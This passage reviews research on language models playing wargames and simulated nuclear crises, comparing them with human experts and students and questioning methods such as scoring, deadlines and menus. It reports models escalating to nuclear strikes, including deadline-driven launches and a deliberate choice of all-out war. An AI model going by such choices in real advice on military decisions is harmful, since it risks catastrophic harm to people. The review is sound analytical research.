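- Its crew had either basic or extensive training.
- After the misfire, China either moves to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan or protests and calls for calm.

The team's first move does not affect its second, so the game is closer to a written scenario study than to a true wargame. But this also means people and models face the same situation at each move.

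In the simulated games, one model played the whole team. It received the briefing and descriptions of six players based on the experts' survey answers, wrote the players' conversation, and then listed the team's choices. Ten simulated teams played each of the eight combinations of factors, for a total of 80 games per configuration of model and instructions.

### What counts as a match

GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 13 of the 21 actions, and GPT-4 matched them on eight. A match means there was no statistically significant difference in how often the model and the experts chose the action. This standard is lenient with only 21 human teams. For example, if 50% of human teams and 70% of simulated teams chose diplomacy, the margin of error on the 20-point gap would be about 24 points, so diplomacy would count as a match.

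In an updated version of the study, Lamparth and colleagues doubled the number of experts and added GPT-4o.

| Model | Actions matched, 107 experts in 21 teams | Actions matched, 214 experts in 48 teams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 9 |

A larger sample makes real differences easier to detect, so the rise in matches is mildly encouraging. It suggests that some of the earlier gaps were due to chance in the first sample of experts.

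GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, matched the most actions (16), but the count gives every action equal weight. A researcher who chose a model by this count would have picked the most confrontational of the three. GPT-3.5 was 23 percentage points more likely than GPT-4 to fire at Chinese vessels and 52 points more likely to call up civilians.

GPT-4 came closest to people on a different measure, consistency between moves. Human teams whose first move was aggressive had a 94% probability of an aggressive second move, compared with 65% for teams whose first move was de-escalatory, a difference of 29 percentage points. The difference was 26 points for GPT-4 and 13 or 14 for the other two models.

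### The disappearing effect of weapon accuracy

In the first version of the study, the AI system's accuracy significantly affected the models' choices but not the experts'. This difference may be due to sample size rather than to how models and experts respond. For an action that about half the teams choose, an effect would have to be roughly 22 percentage points to be detectable in 80 simulated games, but about 43 points to be detectable with 21 human teams. A 30-point effect in both groups would therefore have appeared only in the models' results. Lamparth and colleagues did notice a tendency towards an effect among the experts.

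In the updated version, accuracy has no significant effect on any model, while crew training now affects GPT-3.5. Other figures for the simulated games are almost identical in the two versions, so the change probably comes from the analysis rather than new games. The accuracy result is therefore weak evidence of a difference between models and experts. China's posture is the only factor with a consistent result, affecting the experts and every model in both versions.

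### Debates without disagreement

The simulated officials hardly argued. Almost every player spoke once, stated a preference and agreed with the others. In one of GPT-4's conversations, the deputy secretary of state preferred to hold fire at all costs, but conceded in the same speech that this might be impractical and supported the majority's choice. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony", and it persisted when they told the models that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. It resembles the excessive consensus that Shao found when agents replayed human discussions of a logic puzzle.

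Even so, the models chose more aggressive actions after simulating a debate than when they stated the team's decision directly. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. Debates also led all three models to select more actions than people did. How human a model appears therefore depends partly on the length of the conversation, a technical setting with no human equivalent.

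### Pacifists and sociopaths

Researchers often run wargames to find out how players' backgrounds affect their decisions. The models were unsuitable for this purpose, because changing the simulated players' ages, genders and professions made no significant difference to any action. Lamparth and colleagues also described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in either move with any of the models.

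This null result is more informative than those in the study of simulated chief executives. With 80 games per configuration, the researchers could expect to detect a gap of about 15 points in any action. Real pacifists and sociopaths would surely differ by more than that on whether to fire at fishing boats.

The setup may be partly responsible, since one model wrote the lines of six people whose traits appeared in a long briefing. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a model might respond better to a persona if it played only one character or were trained further for each player. The models tested are also old, and Bose found that a one-sentence persona could change how often a newer model refused a task. Researchers should therefore test whether a model responds to personas before using it to compare leaders.

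*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that presented the inspection as aggression.

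The attachés and outside experts on Russia recognised this mixture of pressure and deniability, but many found the model too rational. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons, reacted disproportionately or approached another head of state directly. Wolfe attributes much of this to the prompt, which penalised escalation and gave the Putin regime the greatest weight in decisions without describing how Putin takes risks.

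Wolfe recommends adding a detailed psychological profile of the leader. That could help, but the pacifists and sociopaths show that a description alone may change nothing. The exercise also had no human team playing Russia, so the evaluators compared the AI with their own opinion of how Russia behaves. They knew they were assessing an AI, which may have made them quicker to find it too logical.

### Are models more warlike than people?

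The Taiwan study's results are more mixed than Payne's summary that models were significantly more aggressive than experts. All three models were more likely than the experts to choose "hold fire unless fired upon". GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI system select targets. The second move showed no clear pattern.

The study's measure of aggressiveness is also debatable, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge. It counts 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including defending and preserving the status quo through deterrence. The models' behaviour depended on the briefing in unexpected ways. GPT-3.5 was 17 points more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

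A smaller exercise based on the same scenario suggests the opposite. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) compared a human team with GPT-4, each facing a Chinese side played by people. The human team threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 mostly tried to reduce tensions. China backed down against the human team, but against GPT-4 it attacked the Kinmen and Matsu islands in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan.

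We can't conclude that the model's caution caused the invasion, because each side played only one game and the people playing China were Americans who were not fully separated from the human team's discussions. But the exercise illustrates, as the two-move game could not, that an opponent may respond to a difference in style in a way that changes the course of the crisis.

Concern about machine players is older than language models. Levin and Builder's *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* (1982) describes a project at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that automated every part of a wargame, including the players. Lamparth and colleagues report that early US efforts to replace human players with computers led to more "rational" play and more use of nuclear weapons. They cite Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), but that article mainly compares two RAND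 games of the 1950s that both had human players.

RAND's mathematicians designed one of these games. Players managed simplified economies and armies, and a table gave the damage from a hydrogen bomb as fixed percentages of population, capital and forces. Players used nuclear weapons several times, and in one round the United States and the Soviet Union used hydrogen bombs among their first moves. RAND's social scientists then designed a more realistic version in which regional specialists played governments and referees judged whether their moves were feasible. They played it four times without anyone using a nuclear weapon.

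Emery argues that the realistic game engaged the players' emotions and made them feel responsible. This is plausible, but the games also differed in players and rules, and there were few rounds of either. Still, people playing an abstract game were quick to use nuclear weapons, so when a model does the same, the cause may be the game's design rather than the lack of a human player.

### Six newer models and groups of students

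Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models that were current at the start of 2026 with students in American graduate programmes. The students had played four exercises on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented one country, company or other organisation, and in every round it chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a menu of three to six options. For example, the group playing the United States in the Taiwan exercise sanctioned members of the Chinese Communist Party, sent a ship through the strait and proposed a summit.

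The table shows how often each model chose exactly the same action as the students.

| Model | First round (63 choices) | Second round (45 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 3 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Random choice would give agreement between 0.17 and 0.33, depending on the number of options on the menu. The top four models therefore did better than chance in the first round, but in the second they are all hard to distinguish from random choice. For instance, the 95% interval for Gemini's 0.33 runs from about 0.20 to 0.47.

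### Why agreement fell

Solopova and colleagues suggest that as a crisis becomes more complex, models update their strategies differently from people. However, the students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while the models gave their decisions for both rounds in a single answer. The models never learned what the other student groups had done, so by the second round the models and students were responding to different events. Each model also decided for every country or organisation in the exercise, while each group of students decided only for its own.

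The mix of exercises also changed after the first round, because the wildfire, where agreement was highest, had only one round. Gemini matched the students on 34 of the 63 first-round choices, 18 of which probably came from the wildfire. If, as an invented example, Gemini matched 14 of those 18, it matched only 20 of the other 45, or 0.44. Its agreement on the other three exercises would then have fallen by 11 points, not 21.

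Agreement was lowest on the Arctic exercise, about tension between the United States and Europe over Greenland. Solopova and colleagues infer that models resemble people more in cooperative settings than in competitive ones. This may be true, but the wildfire exercise also had no second round to lower its average.

A better test of whether agreement falls over time would give the model a record of what every student group did in the first round and ask only for the next decision. The model and the students would then face the same situation, as they did in the two moves of the Taiwan game.

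### Cooperative reasons

The models explained their choices in a cooperative tone. Strategic stability and de-escalation made up between 34% and 38% of their main reasons, followed by economic interests and cooperation with partners. They rarely appealed openly to rivalry or the balance of power.

GPT-4o classified the reasons, so this finding depends on how it applied the researchers' categories. The category for stability and de-escalation also includes deterrence and signals to adversaries, so it could cover attempts to frighten an opponent as well as attempts to calm one. The study gives no equivalent figures for the students, so we don't know whether their reasons were less cooperative.

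Both models and students chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, which Solopova and colleagues describe as escalation. But the severity labels don't always measure hostility. In the Taiwan exercise, the options for the United States include military operations against China and a complete lifting of tariffs on Chinese goods, both labeled "high" severity. A player who moved from a phone call to lifting every tariff would appear to have escalated despite making a large concession.

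### How often would two human groups agree?

Whether Gemini's 0.54 is good depends on how often two groups of students would choose the same action given the same country and briefing. The score is poor if they would nearly always agree, but if they would agree about half the time, Gemini is as similar to the students as another group of students would be. Researchers call this rate of agreement between people a ceiling, because we can't expect a faithful imitation of people to agree with them more often than they agree with each other.

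Neither study reports a ceiling. The numbers of choices in Solopova and colleagues' study suggest that only one group played each role. If so, they could not have calculated a ceiling.

An invented example shows how low the ceiling could be. Suppose many groups each choose one of five actions, and 50% choose a summit, 20% sanctions, 15% a naval patrol, 10% a cyber operation and 5% a phone call. The probability that two randomly chosen groups agree is the sum of the squared shares, 0.50² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.325.

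| Player | Expected agreement with a human group |
|---|---|
| Another human group | 32.5% |
| Model that chooses each action as often as people do | 32.5% |
| Model that always chooses a summit | 50% |
| Model that chooses at random | 20% |

The model that always makes the most common choice scores higher than the one that reproduces human variety perfectly. A score above the ceiling is therefore possible, but it means that the model is good at predicting the most common choice, not that it resembles people more closely than they resemble each other. Such a model would be useful for making a single forecast but misleading for estimating how often a government might do something unusual, which is often the more important question in a crisis.

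Lamparth and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing how often models and experts choose each action over many games. Two random samples from the same population of experts would differ significantly on about one of the 21 actions by chance, so we can expect at most about 20 matches from a model. The models' 16, 10 and nine matches all fall short of that. A more demanding benchmark would test whether models differ from experts more than groups of experts, such as military officers and academics, differ from each other.

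League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, similarly argue that researchers should judge AI players against human play, not perfection, and point out that human players vary in ways no experiment can fully control. Solopova and colleagues do report how well the models agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.41 among the six models and 0.39 with the students included, so the students hardly stood out from the models. But we can't tell from this how much two groups of students would have differed.

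### Experts, students and presidents

A model that reached the ceiling would resemble players, not leaders in a crisis. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach is more confident than Tecott that players behave like real decision-makers, because their choices have consequences. This argument gives less support to the Taiwan game, where the first move had no consequences, and it provides no basis for choosing players.

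Players' experience appears to affect how readily they use nuclear weapons. Emery describes Reid Pauly's study of 26 wargames from 1958 to 1972, played by diplomats, military officers and civilian strategists. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of the games, whereas Payne's simulated leaders, discussed in the next section, rarely refrained from using them. Pauly also found that these elite players were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than non-elite players. If students are less cautious than officials, a model could become more like students and less like the officials who would make the decisions.

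Games may also distort the behaviour of experienced players. League and Dawson say that games give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. A president can often wait for more information, while people who have given up a day for a wargame expect something to happen.

Taking part in a game can make people more careful, too. One participant in the RAND social scientists' game observed that colleagues who had called for bold policies in their publications usually became cautious once they had to make the decisions. This gap between what people write and what they decide is a particular problem for language models, which learn mostly from writing. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that states publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while private discussions of the limits of those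 threats probably never reach a model's training data.

A simulated leader may therefore follow the positions strategists publish rather than act as they would in a crisis. Researchers could test this by asking strategists who have published on nuclear policy to play a crisis game, then checking whether a model's choices are closer to their published positions or to their decisions in the game.

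## Simulated nuclear crises without human players

In most simulated nuclear crises, language models play every side, so researchers cannot compare the models' choices with those of people in the same game. The models often use nuclear weapons, and researchers disagree about why.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models of the time. Eight agents each governed a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Every day, each agent wrote down its private reasoning and chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. A separate model then summarised the consequences. Some runs began after an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began without any incident.

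To measure escalation, the researchers scored each action: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for maintaining the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. A nation that takes one de-escalating action and one posturing action therefore scores 2, which counts as escalation. All five models had positive average scores from the first day. Their scores were higher on the last day than on the first in every scenario, although most increases were not statistically significant.

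GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in roughly 0.2% of their actions. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm, launched nuclear strikes in about 7% of its actions. It justified one of them with the words "We have it! Let's use it." An agent choosing at random would launch strikes at about the same rate, because they make up two of the 27 available actions. Rivera and colleagues note that GPT-4-Base also spread its choices much more evenly than the other models did. Its strikes therefore look more like the result of near-random choices than of a preference for nuclear war.

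### Twenty-one games between three models

Payne's tournament used newer models and a more elaborate game. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

Each turn, both leaders simultaneously made an assessment and a forecast, then chose a public signal and a private action. They also had to explain any difference between their forecast and their action. A side won outright when its lead in territory reached five points.

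The program also created accidents. When a leader chose nuclear signalling or anything more severe, the program sometimes replaced the choice with an option one to three steps higher. The leader learned that this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the more severe action. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, which begins with a strike on a military target. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening the enemy's cities. The one game without tactical use was GPT-5.2's match against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

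The 95% figure may slightly overstate how often a leader used a nuclear weapon. It includes every action at or above 450 on the hidden scale, and a threat against cities scores 850 without involving a strike. Payne mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Some of the strikes may also have been accidents, because the option just above a nuclear threat is a limited nuclear strike.

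All-out nuclear war, meaning an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, happened three times. Two of these attacks were GPT-5.2's, but both resulted from the accident rule, which could move a chosen action up by as many as three steps. Several footnotes in Payne's paper list them as GPT-5.2's choices, but the main text explains that they were accidents. In one game, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, the option just below all-out war, so any accident would have led to all-out war. In the other, it had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident moved the action up the full three steps.

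Gemini deliberately chose all-out war on the fourth turn of a scenario called First Strike Crisis. According to the briefing, the side that struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini may have been reckless, but it was also following that advice.

*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a short account of the tournament, adds that the models showed little horror at the prospect of all-out nuclear war, even though the prompts had reminded them of its effects. They did treat it as different in kind from using nuclear weapons on the battlefield, which they discussed as one more step in a conflict.

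### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

The table's win counts exclude games that models played against themselves. Average severity uses the hidden scale, on which a full-scale conventional assault is 80 and forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons is 175.

| Model | Wins, open-ended games | Wins, games with a deadline | Average severity, open-ended | Average severity, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
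| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with a deadline (75%). This is a small sample. If the six wins had fallen among the 12 games by chance, GPT-5.2 would have lost all four open-ended ones about 3% of the time (15 of 495 possible combinations). The mix of opponents also differed, since GPT-5.2 faced Claude, the strongest player without a deadline, in three of the four open-ended games but in only three of the eight others. Still, against Claude alone, GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games and won all three with a deadline.

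Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's actions more clearly than its results. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only one of its five open-ended games, including the one against itself, but in all eight games with a deadline. On the last turn of the contest over mining permits, it was behind and wrote that the alternative to a nuclear strike was "certain strategic defeat", then launched a strike and won.

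Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the developer trains a model towards answers that people have rated highly. On this view, the training sets a high threshold for escalation, but a deadline can push the model past it. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can verify this.

We also can't be sure that the deadline itself caused the change, because each deadline belonged to particular scenarios. In one scenario other than First Strike Crisis, the leader was told that defeat would mean the destruction of the regime and that "all options must be considered". The mining scenario is better evidence for the effect of time, since it threatens only economic and technological decline, but it also gives the whole prize to whoever is ahead at the end. Payne mentions early rounds of First Strike Crisis without an enforced deadline,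 in which GPT-5.2 chose to de-escalate. Those rounds are close to the comparison we want, but they don't appear to be among the 21 games.

The other two models' average severity barely changed with a deadline. A political scientist studying whether deadlines make presidents more aggressive would therefore reach a different conclusion using GPT-5.2 than using Claude or Gemini, and there are no human results to show which conclusion is right.

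### What the rules and briefings encouraged

The models never made a concession in more than 600 choices, although eight of their options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that the models may have learned to escalate but not to give in, or may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

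The rules are a simpler explanation. The side that takes the more severe action gains territory, so a leader that concedes normally loses ground, and no rule lets both sides benefit from a settlement. The briefings also warned against giving way. In one scenario, allies have said they will reconsider their security commitments if the leader backs down. A player who understood this game would rarely concede, whatever they thought of nuclear war. But the rules don't explain why no leader with a comfortable lead made even a symbolic gesture, which would have carried little risk.

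Payne also reports that threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after actions at the nuclear level, which include signals and threats. Here too, players that backed down lost territory. Because every game begins in the middle of a crisis, the tournament can't show whether nuclear weapons deter countries from starting one, which is the main purpose of deterrence.

The leaders' profiles complicate Payne's conclusions about the models' personalities. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it embraced unpredictability, but Premier Beta's profile already described the leader as unpredictable and "intuitive with bravado". When Gemini played Beta, it repeated that phrase almost word for word to describe its own style. Claude also called its unpredictable reputation an advantage when it played Beta. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its distinctive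 pattern. There is some support for this in how often the models' actions matched their signals, which was only 50% of the time for Gemini, compared with 72% for Claude and 75% for GPT-5.2, so the profile probably explains Gemini's words better than its behaviour.

### Training texts or the design of the game

Panda and Reddie blame the models' training texts. The classic works of nuclear strategy, by Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn and others, analyse threats, commitment and resolve. Far less has been published on how to keep a conventional war from turning nuclear, how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear war. Models trained on this literature are therefore exposed to many more arguments for escalating than for stopping. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists write more about restraint, partly to improve the training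 data for future models.

Rivera and colleagues had already proposed this explanation in 2024 and said it needed testing. It is plausible, but it cannot explain why models behave so differently in the same game, since Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were all presumably trained on Schelling and Kahn. Three of Payne's games used the scenario about wavering allies. The game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities, the one between GPT-5.2 and Claude reached a nuclear strike on a military base, and the one between two copies of GPT-5.2 stopped at signalling.

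League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, suspect that the design of the games leads to escalation. They ran their own simulated crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute, and expected it to escalate. The AI players, which set their own aims and described their moves in free text, carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

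This result suggests that the goal mattered, because the players wrote their moves freely in all three versions. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so chance could have produced the difference. They also cannot say why their first two versions were so much calmer than Payne's games, since they had removed both the goal and the menu. They call the source of escalation an open question.

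An older test provides some evidence against the importance of goals. Rivera and colleagues reran their game with several changes to the prompt, removing the nations' goals in one version and telling the agents in another that the crisis was only a simulation. Neither change significantly affected the average escalation score for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. But each version had only ten runs per model, and the agents without goals were still given descriptions of their nations' rivalries and the same 27 actions to choose from.

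Panda and Reddie also endorse a hypothesis they attribute to Payne, that training on human feedback makes models more likely to escalate. But Payne argues nearly the opposite, crediting this training with GPT-5.2's restraint. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base are nearly the same model with and without this training, but the base model's near-random choices make the comparison hard to interpret.

### Changing the temperature and the prompt

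In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether users can reduce escalation without retraining a model. They repeated the 14-day game with Mistral 7B, a small open model, starting from the scenario without any incident. In some runs they lowered the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words, and in others they changed the prompt. They ran each version ten times.

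| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Prompt to weigh objectives against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | −28% |
| Prompt to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%. This is weak evidence against the idea that models escalate because their training data contains too little about restraint, since such a short summary could hardly make up for that gap.

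The effect of temperature suggests that randomness is another cause of escalation. A nuclear strike raises the score 30 times as much as a peaceful act lowers it, so an agent that occasionally makes an unlikely choice will tend to have a higher average. Part of what looks like an aggressive disposition may therefore be noise that the scoring magnifies. This explanation also fits the high scores of GPT-4-Base.

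The effect of the de-escalation prompt is less surprising, since a model that follows instructions should de-escalate more when told to think about de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter's evidence is too limited to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They chose Mistral 7B as a hard test, expecting it to escalate more than the models in the original study, but its baseline of 6.37 was well below GPT-3.5's 20.87 and GPT-4's 9.78 in the same scenario. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so a prompt that made an agent give up too easily would have counted as a success.

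### The same decision in English and Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, kept the game fixed and changed only the language. The model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, against Beta, which does not. It makes a single decision in the tenth and final round, after nine rounds of rising pressure. It chooses a level from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch that eliminates Beta and wins the game). Beta cannot retaliate. Alpha's leadership expects to win, according to the prompt, which contains nothing about civilians or ethics.

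In one scenario Alpha is losing badly, in another the two sides are level, and in the third Alpha is so far ahead that a launch is unnecessary. Touchent tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each of five models launched.

| Model | Losing, English | Losing, Japanese | Level, English | Level, Japanese | Winning, English | Winning, Japanese |
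|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 90 | 93 | 17 | 40 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 97 |

Using Japanese made the Claude models much more restrained, and Gemini Pro too when a launch was unnecessary. GPT-5.2 and the four models not shown launched in most runs whatever the language. French had no consistent effect. When Alpha was winning, French reduced Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to zero but raised Gemini Pro's from 53% to 100%.

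In a second experiment, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the winning scenario and varied the language of the prompt separately from the language it was told to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80% and 7%. The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. Claude had translated the prompts and might have softened the Japanese version, but that cannot explain the drop from 93% to 37%, which occurred with the same English scenario.

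In Japanese, the models often mentioned moral costs and civilian deaths even though the prompt did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts carry associations shaped by Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The only direct mention of that history in the models' reasoning was a single use of the word "Hiroshima" in 8,646 answers.

The experiment is the best evidence so far that training affects escalation independently of the game, since the goal, the available actions and the rules stayed the same. It doesn't show which part of training is responsible. The models may have learned a stronger aversion to nuclear weapons from Japanese books and websites, or the developers' safety training may work differently in Japanese. The launch rates are also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Telling Claude Sonnet to reason in English, which it was presumably doing already, raised its launch rate from 40% to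 93%.

### One model in three studies

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), provides the strongest contrast with Payne's tournament. They asked eight models what a nuclear-armed state, such as France or Pakistan, should do in 76 short escalation scenarios. The options were not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

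GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its behaviour depended heavily on the situation.

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long game, no deadline | Reached tactical nuclear use in 1 of 5 games |
| Payne | Long game with a deadline | Reached it in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Last round, defenceless opponent, told to win | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real state | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

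Part of the gap arises because each game contains many decisions. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31, with two leaders playing about 16 turns each. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). Payne reports 95%, about twice that, so the rest of the gap must come from the models, the scenarios or the rules.

High stakes alone do not seem to make most models more likely to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This significantly increased nuclear threats and use for only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Nuclear escalation may depend on having territory to win, a score and an opponent who responds, none of which their scenarios include.

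Which state the models advised made a larger difference. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. When advising China, for example, the models sometimes referred to its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A researcher who gives a fictional state an aggressive history may similarly decide part of the result in advance.

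Jensen and colleagues also tested the menu of answers by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, the alternatives the models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one of the 40 alternatives included a nuclear element. A fixed menu can therefore exclude compromises that a leader might prefer, though most of the alternatives were close to a listed option.

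Answers to the same question varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This variation is another reason to be careful with conclusions from League and Dawson's few runs or Payne's 21 games.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one scenario and one fixed version of a model. Researchers would vary whether the leader sets its own aims or receives a goal, and whether it chooses its moves from a menu or writes them freely. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. The table shows invented results for 400 runs, 100 in each cell.

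| Share of runs with nuclear use | Leader sets its own aims | Leader told to settle the dispute on its terms |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 5% | 45% |
| Menu | 15% | 90% |

Here the goal raises nuclear use by 40 points with free text and by 75 points with a menu. The menu would thus increase the goal's effect by 35 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. Neither Payne nor League and Dawson could have detected this increase, because neither study varied the goal and the menu separately. If nuclear use were about equally common in all four cells, goals and menus would explain it poorly, and researchers would have more reason to suspect that the model itself was the cause.

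The experiment should also vary the rule that rewards severity, so that in half the runs a mutual concession could leave both sides better off. If the models compromised in those runs, the lack of compromise in Payne's games would look like a sensible response to the rules.

None of this would show whether training texts are the cause. To test that, researchers could train one copy of an open model further on writing about threats and resolve, and another on the same amount of writing about restraint and ending wars, then have both play the same games. If Panda and Reddie are right, the copy trained on restraint should use nuclear weapons less often, even when it has a goal and a menu. The existing evidence suggests that both training and design matter, since GPT-5.2 changed its behavior with the situation and different models behaved differently in the same situation. The experiments would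 show how much each contributes.

### What the games can show about human leaders

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data about the models, and that treating them as a substitute for wargames is a category error because a wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure. League and Dawson agree that such games reveal much more about models than about how people would fight, but they want to broaden the definition of a wargame to include games with any kind of decision-maker. They expect leaders to rely increasingly on AI advice, which would make the models' tendencies worth studying for their own sake.

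A tester who saw GPT-5.2 only in the tournament's open-ended games would have judged it cautious, so anyone evaluating a model for a defence ministry should vary the deadline, the goal and the language.

Payne also hopes to learn about human strategy from the models, but only if researchers first calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning, which the tournament did not do. Payne likens GPT-5.2's optimism about its opponents to human wishful thinking, and Claude's management of escalation to that of skilled leaders. Both comparisons rely on descriptions of human behaviour, since the tournament had no human players.

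Payne also claims that the games support several theories of international relations. This reasoning is partly circular, because the models were trained on text about those theories. When Claude writes about credibility in Schelling's terms, it may be repeating Schelling rather than confirming that leaders think this way. The prompts also supplied some of the evidence. Payne tested the theory that rising powers act before an opportunity disappears and found such reasoning in every relevant game, but in one of them Claude noted that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again".

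League and Dawson propose checking models against human players, mathematically optimal strategies and historical crises, since more runs would only repeat a model's biases. Comparisons with history can mislead, because models may reproduce the events they learned about. In the Napoleonic wargames they ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations that usually ended in stalemates, pauses or coercive bargaining, with nuclear use mostly limited. Its author reached similar conclusions through tabletop exercises and political-military analysis. Agreement between methods is encouraging, but a researcher may bring the same assumptions to all of them.

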